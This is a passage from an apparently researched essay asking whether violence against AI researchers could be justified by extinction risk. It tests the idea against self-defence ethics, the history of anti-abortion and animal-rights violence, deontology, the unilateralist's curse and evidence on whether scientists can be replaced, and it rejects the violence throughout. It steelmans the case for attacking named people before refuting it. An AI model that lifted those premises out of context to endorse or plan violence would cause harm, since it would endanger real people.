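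Kimberly Ferzan, a legal philosopher, thinks a person must be culpable, meaning blameworthy for the threat, to be a legitimate target. McMahan takes a position between hers and Thomson's. His test is whether someone is morally responsible for a threat of unjust harm, through an act that lacks objective justification. He gives the example of a careful driver whose well-maintained car goes out of control and is about to kill a pedestrian. The driver is blameless, but he chose to set a heavy machine in motion and knew that driving carries a small risk, so McMahan thinks it is fairer for the driver to die than the pedestrian. McMahan doesn't consider a man liable for making a call on a phone that a villain has secretly connected to a bomb, because the man could not have foreseen the danger.

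Lazar objected that this is too little responsibility to make anyone liable to be killed. The pedestrian also knew that cars sometimes go out of control, and chose to walk near a road. Quong also thinks the driver is not liable, but for a different reason. In his view, a person becomes liable by treating others as if they lacked rights they have. Careful driving benefits people enough to justify its risks, so nobody has a right that others refrain from it.

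These theories have different implications for two kinds of AI developer. One knows the work might kill a great many people and carries on without an adequate reason. The other reasonably but wrongly believes the work makes everyone safer.

| Theory | Reckless developer | Sincere but mistaken developer |
|---|---|---|
| Thomson | Liable if the work will in fact kill people | The same, because fault is irrelevant when a life is at stake |
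| Ferzan | Liable, because recklessness is culpable | Not liable |
| McMahan | Liable, and to more harm than a careful person | Perhaps liable, but to less harm |
| Quong | Probably liable, for ignoring other people's rights | Probably not liable if the mistake is only about the danger |

Quong's claim that the mistaken developer is not liable is controversial. The philosopher David Clark thinks a mistake about whether an act endangers anyone can make a person liable, as can a mistake about rights.

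Philosophers also disagree about people who contribute only a little to a threat. Thomson treated anyone with no causal part in the danger as a bystander, and allowed that someone with a minimal part might count as one too. McMahan and Cécile Fabre have argued that many civilians contribute too little to an unjust war to be liable to be killed. Helen Frowe, in *Defensive Killing* (2014), is more willing to hold small contributors liable. In a case from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy that supports her view, a man holds his victim down in a bathtub and offers $20 to anyone who will help to drown her. A hundred and ten people each pour in a litre of water, and 100 litres is enough to drown her. None of them makes a difference to whether she dies, but if she could escape only by killing one of them, it seems permissible for her to do so.

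### A researcher among thousands

Thomson drew her conclusion about people who will certainly kill you, and explicitly left open what to say about people who only might. There is at most a 10 per cent chance that AI researchers will kill everyone, on the median estimate in the survey by Katja Grace and colleagues.

A low probability of harm doesn't by itself rule out self-defence, though. If a man points a revolver at you with one bullet in its six chambers, you may defend yourself before he pulls the trigger. But the odds in that case are known, whereas informed people disagree widely about extinction risk. You also know that disarming the man will remove the danger. Harming one researcher would leave AI development and nearly everyone who works on it in place.

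A person who acts on a mistaken forecast may also become the unjust attacker. McMahan imagined the innocent twin of an escaped murderer, whose car breaks down near a house. When he knocks to ask for help, the frightened resident mistakes him for the murderer and lunges at him with a knife. The resident's mistake is reasonable, but McMahan thinks the resident is still liable, so the twin may kill him in self-defence. Someone who attacks a researcher over a danger that turns out not to exist is in the resident's position, but has more time to think and much weaker evidence. On McMahan's theory, a guard would not wrong the attacker by shooting him if that were the only way to save the researcher.

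Having made only a small contribution is weak protection against liability. Thousands of people contribute to a leading AI model, but a tiny share of responsibility for everyone's death could still be a lot of responsibility, and the bathtub case suggests that it might be enough. However, the helpers in that case know that the man wants to drown his victim, and hardly anyone in AI is knowingly helping someone who wants to kill. The philosopher who invents the case can also stipulate that killing one helper lets the victim escape, but there is no such guarantee that killing a researcher would save anyone. If every small contribution made a person liable, everyone who pays for a chatbot would be liable too, which few people tempted by the stakes argument would accept.

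Many decisions by other people lie between a researcher's work today and anyone's death, including what managers train, what companies release and what governments allow. Some philosophers think that only the person who directly poses a threat is liable to be killed, unless others are acting together with him. McMahan disagrees. He thinks an official who invents bad legal arguments for torture can be liable to a proportionate harm if this would prevent the torture, even though someone else carries it out. He thinks a murderer's mother is not liable, although the murderer would not exist without her, because having a child doesn't cause the murder in the right way. McMahan did not try to specify exactly which causes are of the right kind. AI researchers fall somewhere between the official and the mother, depending on what they did and what others later do with it.

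If a dangerous AI system isn't a moral agent, it can't take over the blame from its makers, who resemble people who let a tiger out of a cage. But people have not yet made most of the decisions that would come before its release. As long as they can decide differently, the harm can be averted without hurting anyone, so it is hard to call an attack on researchers necessary.

Many researchers also sincerely believe that their work lowers the risk. If they are right, they are not liable on McMahan's theory, because he thinks an objectively justified act can't make a person liable. If they are wrong, their good intentions are a weaker defence. McMahan considered an ambulance driver who loses control on the way to an accident, and found no principled point at which the reason for driving becomes good enough to cancel liability.

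So whether a researcher is liable may depend on something nobody knows. For example, researchers concerned about safety did much to develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. The technique also helped turn language models into popular products, and people in the field still disagree about whether it made the world safer. An attacker would have to answer such questions before he could know whether his victim was liable, and if he guessed wrong, he would have harmed someone who was reducing the danger he feared.

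Proportionality is the easiest condition for the stakes argument to satisfy. If harming a liable person prevented extinction, almost any harm to them would be proportionate. But an attack also endangers people who are not liable, and only a far larger benefit could justify harming them. A fire at a researcher's home, for example, threatens children, neighbours and firefighters.

### The most that a defender of violence could claim

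Suppose a defender of violence takes the most permissive view available on each point, whether or not these views are consistent with each other. The defender can then make four claims.

1. *Sincerity is no protection.* On Thomson's theory, even a blameless person can be liable. But she meant people who will otherwise certainly kill, and nobody can show that this is true of AI researchers.
2. *Small and distant contributions count.* The bathtub case and the torture official both support this. In each of them, though, harming the contributor prevents the harm, and nobody has shown that harming a researcher would.
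3. *Nobody needs to be liable.* Many philosophers think a bystander may divert a runaway trolley towards one person to save five, although the one has done nothing wrong. They call this a *lesser-evil justification*, and the gap between one death and everyone's is far larger. But the trolley case assumes that diverting the trolley saves the five. Killing a researcher would leave humanity on the track.
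4. *Defence need not wait until the last moment.* If waiting would make rescue impossible, imminence may be the wrong test. Without it, however, the whole case depends on necessity, and the attacker must show that nothing less harmful could work in all the time that remains. Campaigners have been seeking laws and treaties on extinction risk for only a few years.

So even on the combination of views most favourable to it, the argument fails the requirements of necessity and prospect of success. Frowe thinks that force is defensive only if it is a means of averting a threat. By that standard, an attack that leaves AI development running is not defensive. Several of these theories would permit killing someone if that were certain to prevent extinction and nothing else could, but no one is in that position, given the evidence about AI and what is known about its critics' power to stop it.

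Consent may be another obstacle, because some philosophers think that nobody may defend people who validly refuse the help. On a version that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes to Jonathan Parry, a rescuer must not count the benefit to anyone who refuses. Most people would probably not want a stranger to kill on their behalf over a forecast they don't share. But if nine in ten refused, the benefit to the other 800 million people would still count. The lack of consent is a good reason to distrust self-appointed rescuers, but it doesn't defeat the argument on its own.

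### "Justifiable homicide" and abortion

Some opponents of abortion have already acted on this kind of reasoning. In May 2009 Scott Roeder shot George Tiller, a doctor who performed late abortions, at the Kansas church where Tiller was serving as an usher. Roeder wanted to argue in court that the killing was necessary to prevent the murder of unborn children. According to Reason's *Roeder's Rescue* (2010), the judge would not let him because Tiller's work was not legally murder.

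The defence also hoped for a verdict of voluntary manslaughter instead of murder. BMJ's *Protecting Innocent Lives?* (2010) explained that Kansas allowed this verdict if the killer had "an unreasonable but honest belief" that deadly force was justified. Appel, in *Allowing a manslaughter defence brings risk of anarchy*, thought this prospect should disturb law-abiding people on both sides of the abortion debate. The judge did not offer the jurors that option, and they convicted Roeder of first-degree murder, according to the Associated Press' *Sentencing delayed for abortion provider's killer* (2010).

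Bristow (2009) observed in *One family's tragedy, not a political indicator* that both anti-abortion groups and their opponents condemned the killing. *Shall We Protect the Unborn with Murder?* (1997), an earlier law review article, found that most religious leaders who opposed abortion denounced the killing of providers, while a minority called it justifiable homicide.

Critics then made a consistency charge much like the one AI campaigners face. Bleeding Heart Libertarians' *Abortion and Killing in Defense of Others* (2015) applied the ordinary doctrine of defence of others to argue that if abortion were murder, the doctors who performed it would be mass killers, and it would be hard to see why nobody could use force to stop them. In *Abortion*, the legal scholar Kate Greasley raised a related problem, asking how people who really think abortion is murder can make exceptions for rape or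 incest. According to the review *Kate Greasley, Arguments about Abortion*, she also asks in her book whether abortion itself could be justifiable homicide. That question concerns whether a pregnant woman may defend herself against a fetus, supposing it is a person, and not whether anyone may attack her doctor.

Williams (2022) develops the charge in detail in *On anti-abortion violence*. He uses it to attack the belief that a fetus is a person from conception and abortion is almost always wrong, not to recommend violence. He asks readers to imagine a country with lightly guarded camps that each kill hundreds or thousands of sedated young children a year, where every peaceful attempt to close them has failed. Hardly anyone would deny that a resistance group would be justified in using force. Williams argues that if a fetus has the same moral status as those children, the same reasoning applies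 to abortion clinics. It would even permit violence against pregnant women, which he expects nearly everyone to find intolerable.

Anti-abortion writers and organisations, including the ethics commission of the Southern Baptist Convention, have offered several replies, and Williams thinks they all fail. Some argue that nobody may kill intentionally, even in defence of others. Williams answers that this principle either forbids ordinary self-defence or still permits attacks in which a death is a foreseen side effect. The same problem arises when the principle is used to argue against violence towards AI researchers.

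Others say that private individuals may not use planned force against a threat that isn't imminent. Williams points out that someone might come across an abortion that is about to happen. A visitor to an AI company would find people writing code and holding meetings, not an imminent threat, so this objection to violence is much stronger in the case of AI.

Another reply is that violence takes the law into private hands. Williams answers that necessity doesn't require people to keep pursuing hopeless lawful methods, and that opponents of abortion had often run out of effective ones. This is true in principle, but the later history of abortion should make people cautious about calling lawful methods hopeless. In 2022, after decades of campaigning, the US Supreme Court overturned *Roe v. Wade*, which had made abortion a constitutional right. Abortion stayed legal in most of the country, but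 opponents had used the courts to win a change that some of them had thought impossible. The campaign against dangerous AI is much younger, so it has even less reason to give up on the law.

Opponents of abortion also say that killing a doctor is futile because another will take over. Williams replies that the supply of willing doctors is limited. He has a point, because on the opponents' view, preventing a single abortion saves a life even if every other abortion goes ahead. But if one AI researcher stops work and others build the same machine, the risk of extinction is no lower.

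Some philosophers instead start from the judgement that violence is wrong and conclude that the claim used to justify it is false. *The immorality of bombing abortion clinics* argues that if abortion were murder, activists would have a moral licence to bomb clinics, and that since they clearly don't, abortion is not murder. Critics of AI campaigners sometimes reason the same way, but their inference fails because, as Yudkowsky pointed out, moral judgements about violence have no bearing on whether AI would kill everyone. Firm moral judgements can count as evidence in the abortion case because whether a fetus is a person is partly a moral question.

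Defenders of the anti-abortion view have other replies too. Hershenov and Reed (2021) deny that defensive violence to save innocent people is always permissible. *Against Anti-Abortion Violence* objects that Williams's camps leave out the risks, burdens and rights involved in pregnancy. The case for violence against AI researchers doesn't face this second objection, because AI development has no counterpart to pregnancy and a company's interest in building a model is nothing like a woman's claim over her own body.

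The case for violence against AI researchers is weaker in most other respects than the case for violence against abortion providers. If a fetus is a person, a doctor who performs an abortion kills an identifiable victim, soon and almost certainly. An AI catastrophe may never happen, and if it does, it may be years away and a given researcher's work may not have contributed to it. The stakes are larger and nobody disputes the moral status of the victims, but the link between the researcher and the harm is much less certain. Anyone who thinks violence against abortion providers would be wrong even if a fetus were a person therefore has more reason to reject violence against AI researchers.

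### Violence in defence of animals

People kill more than 80 billion land animals for food every year, so anyone who thinks animals have strong rights faces the same argument. Steven Best, an American philosopher, calls using force to protect animals "extensional self-defense", because humans act for creatures that can't defend themselves. The theory of liability doesn't obviously rule this out. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a recent proposal under which harming animals could make a person liable even if animals have no rights.

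Tom Regan, one of the best-known defenders of animal rights, accepted that violence could in principle be right if it protected the innocent, was not excessive, and came after activists had exhausted nonviolent alternatives. He didn't think activists had met that last condition. *Why Pro-Life and Pro-Animal Violence Are Immoral* (Verdict, 2015) considers the argument from extreme situations in which violence could save a life, and rejects violence both against abortion and for animal rights.

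The harm to farmed animals, like the harm feared from AI, has many contributors. A slaughterhouse that loses a worker hires another, because customers still want meat. Those customers contribute too, so a principle that made every contributor liable would make most of the population legitimate targets. Few animal activists accept such a principle, and people who fear AI have the same reason to be wary of it.

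The two cases differ in certainty and timing. Slaughterhouses certainly kill animals, and an activist who sticks to lawful methods knows that millions will die during the campaign. That makes patience harder to defend, yet Regan still thought peaceful methods had to come first. People who fear extinction from AI can't be sure it will happen, and because it hasn't happened yet, they can still try to prevent it without hurting anyone.

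## Whether violence is wrong even if it would work

The self-defence argument for attacking AI researchers fails largely because nobody can show that an attack would stop AI. Even if someone could, many people think the attack would still be wrong, though they disagree about why. Some believe that certain acts are wrong whatever they achieve. Others judge acts by their results, and think that people who allow themselves to kill for a good cause usually misjudge the results.

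### Limits on what anyone may do

*Deontology* is the family of moral theories in which whether an act is right depends on more than its results. *Deontology for Consequentialists*, a post on LessWrong, lists other factors that may matter, including the kind of act, what the person knew and intended, any promises they had made, and the rights of the people affected. None of these depends on what happens afterwards. Someone who throws a firebomb at an occupied house has done wrong even if the fire goes out, and a later fall in extinction risk would not make it right.

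Immanuel Kant wrote in 1785 that we must never treat a person merely as a means to an end. His rule applies rather well to violence against AI researchers. Other people would probably carry on a dead researcher's work, so an attacker's best hope is to stop them by using the victim's death to scare them. Kant allowed no exceptions for good results. He thought it wrong to lie even to a murderer who asks where your friend is hiding, and many people find his ethics too rigid for that reason.

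The philosopher Robert Nozick introduced the term "side constraint" in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) for a limit on how a person may act, as distinct from a goal. Someone whose goal is to have as few murders as possible should murder one innocent person to prevent five other murders, but a constraint against murder forbids this because it applies to what a person does, not to the number of murders in the world. Nozick thought constraints reflect the fact that people have separate lives, and that no larger being exists whose gain could make up for one person's loss. This answers the argument that AI companies violate everyone's rights by endangering them, and that hurting a few researchers would reduce the total number of violations. On this view, the attack would be wrong even if the total fell, because the attacker would be violating the researchers' rights.

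Side constraints alone don't settle whether such violence is wrong, because Nozick's constraints forbid aggression but permit defence against it. A proponent of violence can therefore say that the researchers are the aggressors and have lost their protection. That claim depends on the researchers being liable to defensive harm, which the available arguments don't establish for AI researchers as a group.

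After the attack on Altman's home, Mowshowitz condemned political violence as immoral "even if it were effective". He allowed no exceptions, although he accepts the force a state needs to enforce its laws. One reader objected that nearly every state began in violence and that people sometimes have to rebel against a corrupt one. An absolute ban is indeed hard to defend to people living under a murderous dictatorship. But the usual justification for rebellion is that the rulers have left people no other way to protect themselves, and campaigners against AI in a democracy are not in that position.

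### When the numbers become enormous

If killing one innocent person were certain to save humanity, and nothing else would, an absolute constraint against killing innocent people would require us to let everyone die, probably including that person. Nozick recognized this problem and declined to say whether his constraints could be violated to avoid "catastrophic moral horror".

*Threshold deontology* is the view that moral constraints hold unless respecting them would be catastrophic. Michael Moore, an American legal philosopher, is one of its best-known defenders. He thinks it is wrong to kill an innocent person to save two others, but he doesn't think anyone should allow a nuclear war to avoid killing one. Critics complain that any threshold is arbitrary. If it were a million lives, you could kill an innocent person to save a million people but not to save 999,999. Defenders can reply that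 many moral boundaries are vague but still usable.

Whether threshold deontology supports the stakes argument depends on how the theory treats uncertainty. Extinction itself is above any threshold that anyone has proposed, but an attack might have only a small chance of preventing it. Suppose the threshold is a million lives saved in expectation. An attack with a one-in-a-thousand chance of preventing extinction would save 8 million of the 8 billion people alive in expectation, so it would meet the threshold. If the chance were one in 10,000, the figure would be 800,000 and the attack would fall short, unless the attacker also counted future generations. A constraint that works like this can be overridden whenever someone claims that an attack might prevent extinction, and it offers no protection against Pascal's mugging.

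People who defend thresholds therefore usually require something close to certainty, both that the catastrophe is coming and that the forbidden act would prevent it. The standard examples assume this certainty, as when a bomb is ticking and a prisoner knows where it is and will talk if tortured. Another reason to require it is that the victim's death is certain, and it is hard to justify that death to the victim by pointing to a small chance that it will help.

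In *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977), the American political theorist Michael Walzer applied a similar standard to Britain's bombing of German cities. He thought the bombing might have been defensible while Britain faced a Nazi victory and had no other effective weapon. He called this a *supreme emergency*, and required the danger to be both imminent and extreme. He thought this excuse no longer applied once the Soviet Union and the United States were in the war, and most of the bombing came after that. He also thought that only political communities could use it, and that private individuals may attack only their attackers.

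The evidence about AI falls far short of this standard. Estimates of extinction risk differ enormously, and the chance that any one attack would prevent extinction is much smaller than the chance of extinction. The standard applies only to killing innocent people. If it applied to every response, waiting for certainty could mean acting too late, but a government can regulate a company because of a 5 per cent risk, just as it regulates aircraft because of much smaller ones.

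### Minds that find exceptions

All this may not persuade someone who cares only about results. Yudkowsky (2008) argued in *Ends Don't Justify Means (Among Humans)* that such a person should still follow nearly the same rules. When people asked him in April 2026 whether he would support terrorism if it were practical, he referred them to this essay.

Revolutionaries often start out believing that they are morally better than the corrupt people in power, and end up equally corrupt. Yudkowsky suggested that their belief is sincere at first and has an evolutionary explanation. Seizing power when they could helped their ancestors have children, and sincerely believing that they were doing it for the tribe would have helped them seize it. A person's feeling that a ruthless act would be best for everyone is therefore poor evidence that it would be. Yudkowsky called this running on "corrupted hardware",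 and thought that people who know about the fault should adopt rules to guard against it. One of his rules is that, for the tribe's own sake, nobody should commit murder "even for the good of the tribe".

The rule sounds contradictory, and Yudkowsky explained why he worded it that way. If it forbade only murder that *seems* to benefit the tribe, people would answer that theirs really does. A faulty judgement feels like a fact to the person making it, so the rule is useful only if it still applies when that person is sure it shouldn't.

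Philosophers often test such rules with a case in which pushing one person in front of a train is certain to save five. Yudkowsky considered replying that no human can be that certain, but he thought this was a dodge, because people could really be forced to make such choices. He tried to follow the rule against pushing, but he didn't think it was right in itself. He would not have applied it to a society of AIs with well-calibrated judgement and no inborn tendency to be corrupted by power. For humans, he justified the rule by the results of following it, which he called consequentialism "at one meta-level up". One reader pointed out that philosophers such as R. M. Hare had made similar arguments. Hare thought that a being with perfect knowledge could work out the best act each time, but that ordinary people do better with firm principles.

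The evolutionary story is plausible, but the essay gives little evidence for it. It also fits a man who seizes power better than one who attacks a researcher and expects to go to prison, since it's not obvious what the attacker gains. He may gain a sense of importance or the admiration of strangers, and an inherited bias could mislead him even when following it no longer benefits him. The practical advice doesn't depend on evolution, because many people have killed for a cause that they or others later saw they had misjudged.

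### If everyone with a cause did the same

*Rule consequentialism* supports a similar conclusion without any theory about the human mind. Brad Hooker, its leading contemporary defender, thinks an act is wrong if the best code of rules would forbid it. The best code is the one that would have the best expected results if nearly everyone grew up accepting it. Hooker's own code includes a rule to prevent disasters, which can override other rules, so a person who fears extinction might think rule consequentialism permits violence to prevent it.

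Whether violence is wrong even if it would work depends on how we word the exception to the rule against it. Suppose a moral code forbids private killing unless the killer is convinced that it would prevent a disaster. Some opponents of abortion and some defenders of animals are convinced that they face one. Any exception broad enough to cover someone who attacks a researcher out of fear of AI would also cover someone who attacks that person to get AI sooner. Mowshowitz reports that some supporters of faster development have called for violence against its opponents, on the theory that AI will cure diseases and anyone who delays it is a murderer. Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of the AI industry, said in April that an investor had called for violence against him. About 170,000 people die every day, so someone who thought AI could prevent all these deaths would count a week's delay as more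 than a million lives lost.

Even if the exception covered only killings that really would prevent a disaster, everyone convinced that they were preventing one would still think it covered them, because people can follow a rule only as they understand it.

The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander, in *What Deontological Bars?*, gives the same kind of reason for never assassinating an elected leader, even a very bad one. Some armed person always thinks a given leader's policies will kill thousands, so without the rule every leader would face constant attempts on their life, and the country would collapse or become a security state. In most cases the would-be assassin is wrong about the results. He thinks even a brilliant forecaster who correctly predicts that a particular assassination would turn out well should hold back, because far more people believe they have this ability than have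 it, and the only stable arrangement is one in which nobody acts on such predictions.

Alexander admits that he can't state the principle behind this neatly. "Act as you would want everyone to act" correctly forbids assassination, but it also seems to require Ukraine to abolish its army, since the world would be better if every country did. He settles on a rough rule that people shouldn't do what would be bad if everyone did it, unless others have already broken the norm so badly that anyone who keeps it is certain to lose. He worries that people who want to break a norm will always find signs that it has already collapsed. He does not think the recent attempts to assassinate Donald Trump give Republicans any right to retaliate, and by the same reasoning the April attack gives nobody a right to attack campaigners.

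*Deontological bars should reference the actor's beliefs*, a reply to Alexander, argues that if there is a rule against helping a company that is likely to cause extinction, a person breaks it only if they think the company is likely to do so. A commenter answered that the point of a rule is to coordinate people with different beliefs, including people who think following it would be wrong in this case. This disagreement affects how we judge AI researchers, many of whom think their work is safe, but it matters much less for violence, because an attacker intends to hurt someone. The post also says that a person can break a rule even if they think the rule permits what they are doing, so an attacker's sincere belief that the attack is justified doesn't excuse it.

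If someone really could save humanity by killing one person, and knew it, following a rule against killing would produce a terrible result. Kantians can reply that their objection to killing never depended on results, but a rule consequentialist has to say that the rule is still worth having because such people are so rare and so hard to tell from the deluded. Critics have long called this rule worship. Accepting that terrible result in theory seems reasonable when no one can produce a real example of such a person.

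### The most confident person acts first

*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes a problem that arises when many people can each act alone. The person who most overestimates the value of an act is the most likely to do it, even if everyone is unselfish and reasons without bias. The paper calls this the *unilateralist's curse*. In one of its examples, twenty countries can each cool the planet by spraying particles into the upper atmosphere. Nineteen decide that this would be a mistake, but the twentieth disagrees and cools the planet anyway.

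In their model, each person wants to act only if acting would do good overall. Nobody knows the act's true value, so each person makes an estimate that is too high or too low by a random amount. Suppose the true value is negative, and p is the chance that any one person wrongly estimates it as positive. If N people make their estimates independently, the chance that at least one of them gets it wrong is

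P = 1 − (1 − p)^N

Suppose the act is moderately harmful, and its true value is below zero by one standard deviation of the error in people's estimates. Each person has about a 16 per cent chance of judging it good. If four people judge it independently, the chance that at least one thinks it good is about 50 per cent.

Suppose that an attack on AI researchers would not be justified, and that 1,000 people who fear extinction each have a 0.1 per cent chance of wrongly deciding that it would be. The chance that at least one of them makes this mistake is 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63 per cent. With 100 people it would be about 10 per cent, and with 5,000 more than 99 per cent. So even if nearly everyone in a movement is sensible, the movement may well contain someone who wrongly believes that an attack is justified. These numbers are invented, and most people who decide that an attack would be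 justified will never carry one out.

The calculation assumes that people make this mistake independently, which is unrealistic for people who read the same essays and follow the same news. This assumption overstates how often someone will make the mistake and leaves out the danger that several people will make it together. Suppose that nobody makes it in nine years out of ten, but in the tenth a frightening event raises everyone's chance to 1 per cent. Each person's average chance is still 0.1 per cent, and the chance that someone makes the mistake in any given year falls from 63 per cent to about 10 per cent. In the bad year, however, about ten people make it at once, and some of them may encourage each other.

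Bostrom and his co-authors proposed a *principle of conformity*, under which people who can act alone should become less willing to do so, by enough to cancel out the curse. They can share their evidence and reasoning, for example. If they can't talk to one another, each can estimate what the act would be worth if they were the most optimistic person in the group, since their decision matters only in that case. In one version of the model, if only one person can act, they should do so whenever their estimate is above zero. The threshold rises to 0.54 standard deviations if two people can act, and to about 1 if four can.

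A person planning violence would find it hard to follow this advice. He has to keep his plan secret from most of the people who could talk him out of it, and anyone he does trust may share his mistakes. Still, he can see that a great many people have heard the same arguments about extinction and have not attacked anyone. Some of them may be held back only by fear of prison, and their restraint is little evidence of whether an attack would help. But many have said publicly that it would do harm, and he should ask what he knows that they don't.

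The unilateralist's curse is not in itself a reason to think an act is bad. If attacks did reduce the risk, it would be more likely that someone did the right thing if more people were able to carry them out. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a critique of the idea, points out that Bostrom and his co-authors admit that history does not clearly support their principle. A good deal of the world's progress has come from people who ignored the majority. But a society can usually test an unpopular invention or idea and drop it if it turns out to be bad, whereas it can't undo a killing.

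Armstrong (2016) argued in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* that society already has ways of containing the curse. A researcher who finds a promising but possibly harmful drug can usually pass it on for testing, because the later stages exist to catch dangers. Laws against private violence are a similar safeguard, since under them one person's belief is not enough to decide who may be hurt. Armstrong thought the curse mattered most for new technologies that are poorly regulated and carry a small chance of disaster, and gave future AI as an example. If several companies could each build a dangerous system, the one that most underestimates the danger may build it first. People who use the curse to argue against violence should accept that it also counts against the companies.

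### What to tell someone who is tempted

These arguments bear on the complaint that campaigners condemned the April attack mainly as ineffective. The AI Daily Brief, a newsletter, reported one version of this complaint, made by an X account called Accelerate Harder. The complaint had some basis, since Nate Soares had warned that leaders feel like cowards if they support a cause after someone has killed for it, and the security researcher Jeff Ladish had asked anyone considering violence to remember that "there are actual ways to help."

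The complaint is unfair as a description of the whole movement, because two of its organizations objected to the attack on Sam Altman's home on more than tactical grounds. In the Future of Life Institute's *FLI CEO's statement on the attack against Sam Altman's home* (2026), Anthony Aguirre called the attack "despicable" and "utterly indefensible". PauseAI's *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026) said that everyone deserves to be safe, including Altman and his family.

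After the attack, one LessWrong member tried to explain why there is still good reason to be uneasy about purely practical condemnations of violence. Most people expect to hear that terrorism is wrong. When they hear a long argument that it wouldn't work instead, they realise that the speaker isn't using the moral code they know, and they can't tell what else he might talk himself into. Terms such as "deontology" make this worse, because a listener who can't follow the reasoning can't predict where it will lead. By condemning violence as immoral, the speaker assures listeners that they are safe from him whatever the evidence turns out to be.

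People on the other side were thinking about how to dissuade someone tempted by violence. Yudkowsky wrote in April that he could have told the critics that campaigners are good people with morals, but that this would convince only some readers, while "It would not work" was an answer for everyone. Others agreed that trying to murder Altman would be evil, but doubted that saying so would persuade someone contemplating terrorism.

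The practical argument can also fail to dissuade someone tempted by violence. One reader of Yudkowsky's essay noticed that it moved between two claims, that violence does no good at all and that it does less good than peaceful work. The second is easier to defend. If a campaigner insists on the first, a tempted person who thinks of one attack in history that achieved something may stop believing the rest of the argument. Nobody seems to have tested which kind of argument actually dissuades people who are considering violence against AI researchers, so both sides are guessing.

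The LessWrong member who had explained the public's unease wanted someone to show, in terms a layperson could follow, that ordinary morality still holds in an extreme emergency. He suggested that people most need to be able to trust each other when the world may be ending, though he admitted he wasn't sure this was true. Rule consequentialism gives his suggestion some support, because any joint plan to control AI requires that people who disagree about the danger can meet without fearing for their lives.

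## Whether violence would slow AI

The third premise of the stakes argument is that harming AI developers would lower the risk of extinction, presumably by slowing their work. The usual reply is that others would do the work instead. *Replaceability* is the degree to which others would take over the work of a person or company that stopped. Nobody has measured it directly for AI. The best evidence comes from fields in which scientists died or someone attacked the people doing the work. That evidence is more mixed than campaigners against violence tend to assume.

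### How the work would carry on

If a company loses a researcher, it hires another. The researcher's colleagues already know most of the work, and people at other companies are usually trying to solve the same problems. A discovery that one person would have made will probably come from someone else a few months later. Executives are also replaced, and their successors answer to the same investors. Yudkowsky thinks that even the head of a leading laboratory would lose the job if they tried to close it.

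Closing a whole company would not change much either. Its staff would join competitors, and other buyers would take the chips it had ordered, because companies want more AI chips than Nvidia, the main supplier, can produce. If a country stopped, laboratories elsewhere would carry on, and a machine capable of killing everyone would be just as dangerous to that country's people if it were built abroad.

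Suppose, for illustration, that 10,000 people do the research that matters and progress is proportional to their number. If one stopped and nobody took over for a year, the field would lose a ten-thousandth of a year's progress, or about 53 minutes. For someone who contributed a hundred times the average, the loss would be less than four days. These figures may be too high, because much of the research has to happen in sequence, so extra people speed it up less than proportionally. Yudkowsky argues for the same reason that shutting down 5 per cent of AI research would delay a dangerous system by less than 5 per cent.

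Competition between companies is close enough to make this plausible. On 7 September 2026, models from Anthropic and OpenAI tied for first place with 53 points on an index by Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. By 29 September, a newer Anthropic model led with 58. The best *open-weight* models, which anyone can download and modify, were not far behind. Xiaomi, a Chinese electronics company, reported a score of 46.3 for its own that month. People could keep using and improving such a model even if the company that made it disappeared.

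These scores measure finished models, though, not how fast one company could take over another's unfinished research. Replacements also take time to learn the job, and only a few companies can pay for the largest training runs. So the argument supports the claim that an attack would have a small effect on the pace of AI, but not that it would have none.

### When eminent scientists die

If a field depends heavily on its leading figures, it should slow down when one of them dies. Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019), in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, tested this on 452 eminent life scientists who died between 1975 and 2003 while still active in research. They used keywords and abstracts to identify 3,076 narrow subfields in which these scientists had recently worked, and compared these subfields with 31,142 similar ones in which the leading scientist had not died.

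After a scientist died, papers by their former co-authors fell by 20.7 per cent relative to the comparison group. Papers by everyone else in the subfield rose by 8.6 per cent, offsetting the whole decline within five years. Total output rose by about 5 per cent, but that estimate is too imprecise to rule out no change. Research grants followed the same pattern.

Most of the new work came from people outside the subfield, and their papers were unusually likely to be highly cited. Azoulay and colleagues think outsiders had been reluctant to challenge a leading figure who was still alive. If something similar happened in AI, killing a prominent researcher could bring in ideas that speed the field up.

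The results also contain some evidence against replaceability. The co-authors' decline was large and did not fade. Newcomers also seemed to move in more slowly where the dead scientist's close colleagues controlled funding or access to journals.

It is unclear how well any of this applies to AI. Most deaths like these were from illness or sudden natural causes, so the survivors had no reason to fear for their own lives. Biologists also work mostly in small, independent groups. The study includes a warning against extending its results to "big science", where expensive equipment concentrates a field in one or a few large teams, as in particle physics. The most advanced AI research is more like particle physics than biology in this respect. But several rival companies own the equipment needed for AI, and each has a strong commercial reason to fill any gap another leaves.

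### The Iranian nuclear programme

States have sometimes killed scientists to stop a technology they feared, which is closer to what an attacker of AI researchers would intend. Two political scientists have collected nearly 100 cases since 1944 in which a state captured, threatened, injured or killed scientists to keep an adversary from acquiring weapons of mass destruction. In Georgia Tech's *Nuclear Scientists Have Long Been Targets in Covert Ops*, they argue that targeting scientists may delay a programme but is unlikely to end it, and could make a government want the weapon more.

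Iran is the best-known recent case. By Georgia Tech's count, ten scientists connected with Iran's nuclear programme died in attacks between 2007 and the war with Israel in June 2025. Other counts are lower, partly because reports of the deaths are unclear. During those years Iran learned to enrich uranium to 60 per cent, a short technical step from weapons grade. It might have got there sooner without the killings. Its decisions also depended on other events, such as the American withdrawal from the agreement that had limited its programme.

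Tobey, a former American nonproliferation official, reviewed the earlier killings and concluded that they could at most delay a weapons programme (Tobey, 2020). Such programmes involve hundreds of important people, and he found it hard to imagine a country that had enough scientists to start one but could not continue it after losing several.

He also pointed out how badly an attacker can misjudge what a scientist is doing. During the Second World War, American intelligence sent an armed officer to a lecture in Zurich by the German physicist Werner Heisenberg, with orders to shoot him if he gave any sign that a German atomic bomb was close. Heisenberg gave none, and the officer left him alone. Even physicists on the American bomb project who had studied with Heisenberg tended to overestimate his part in the German programme, which had not got very far. Thomas Powers, who wrote a history of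 the affair, observed that strange things seem reasonable to people who "know only enough to fear the worst".

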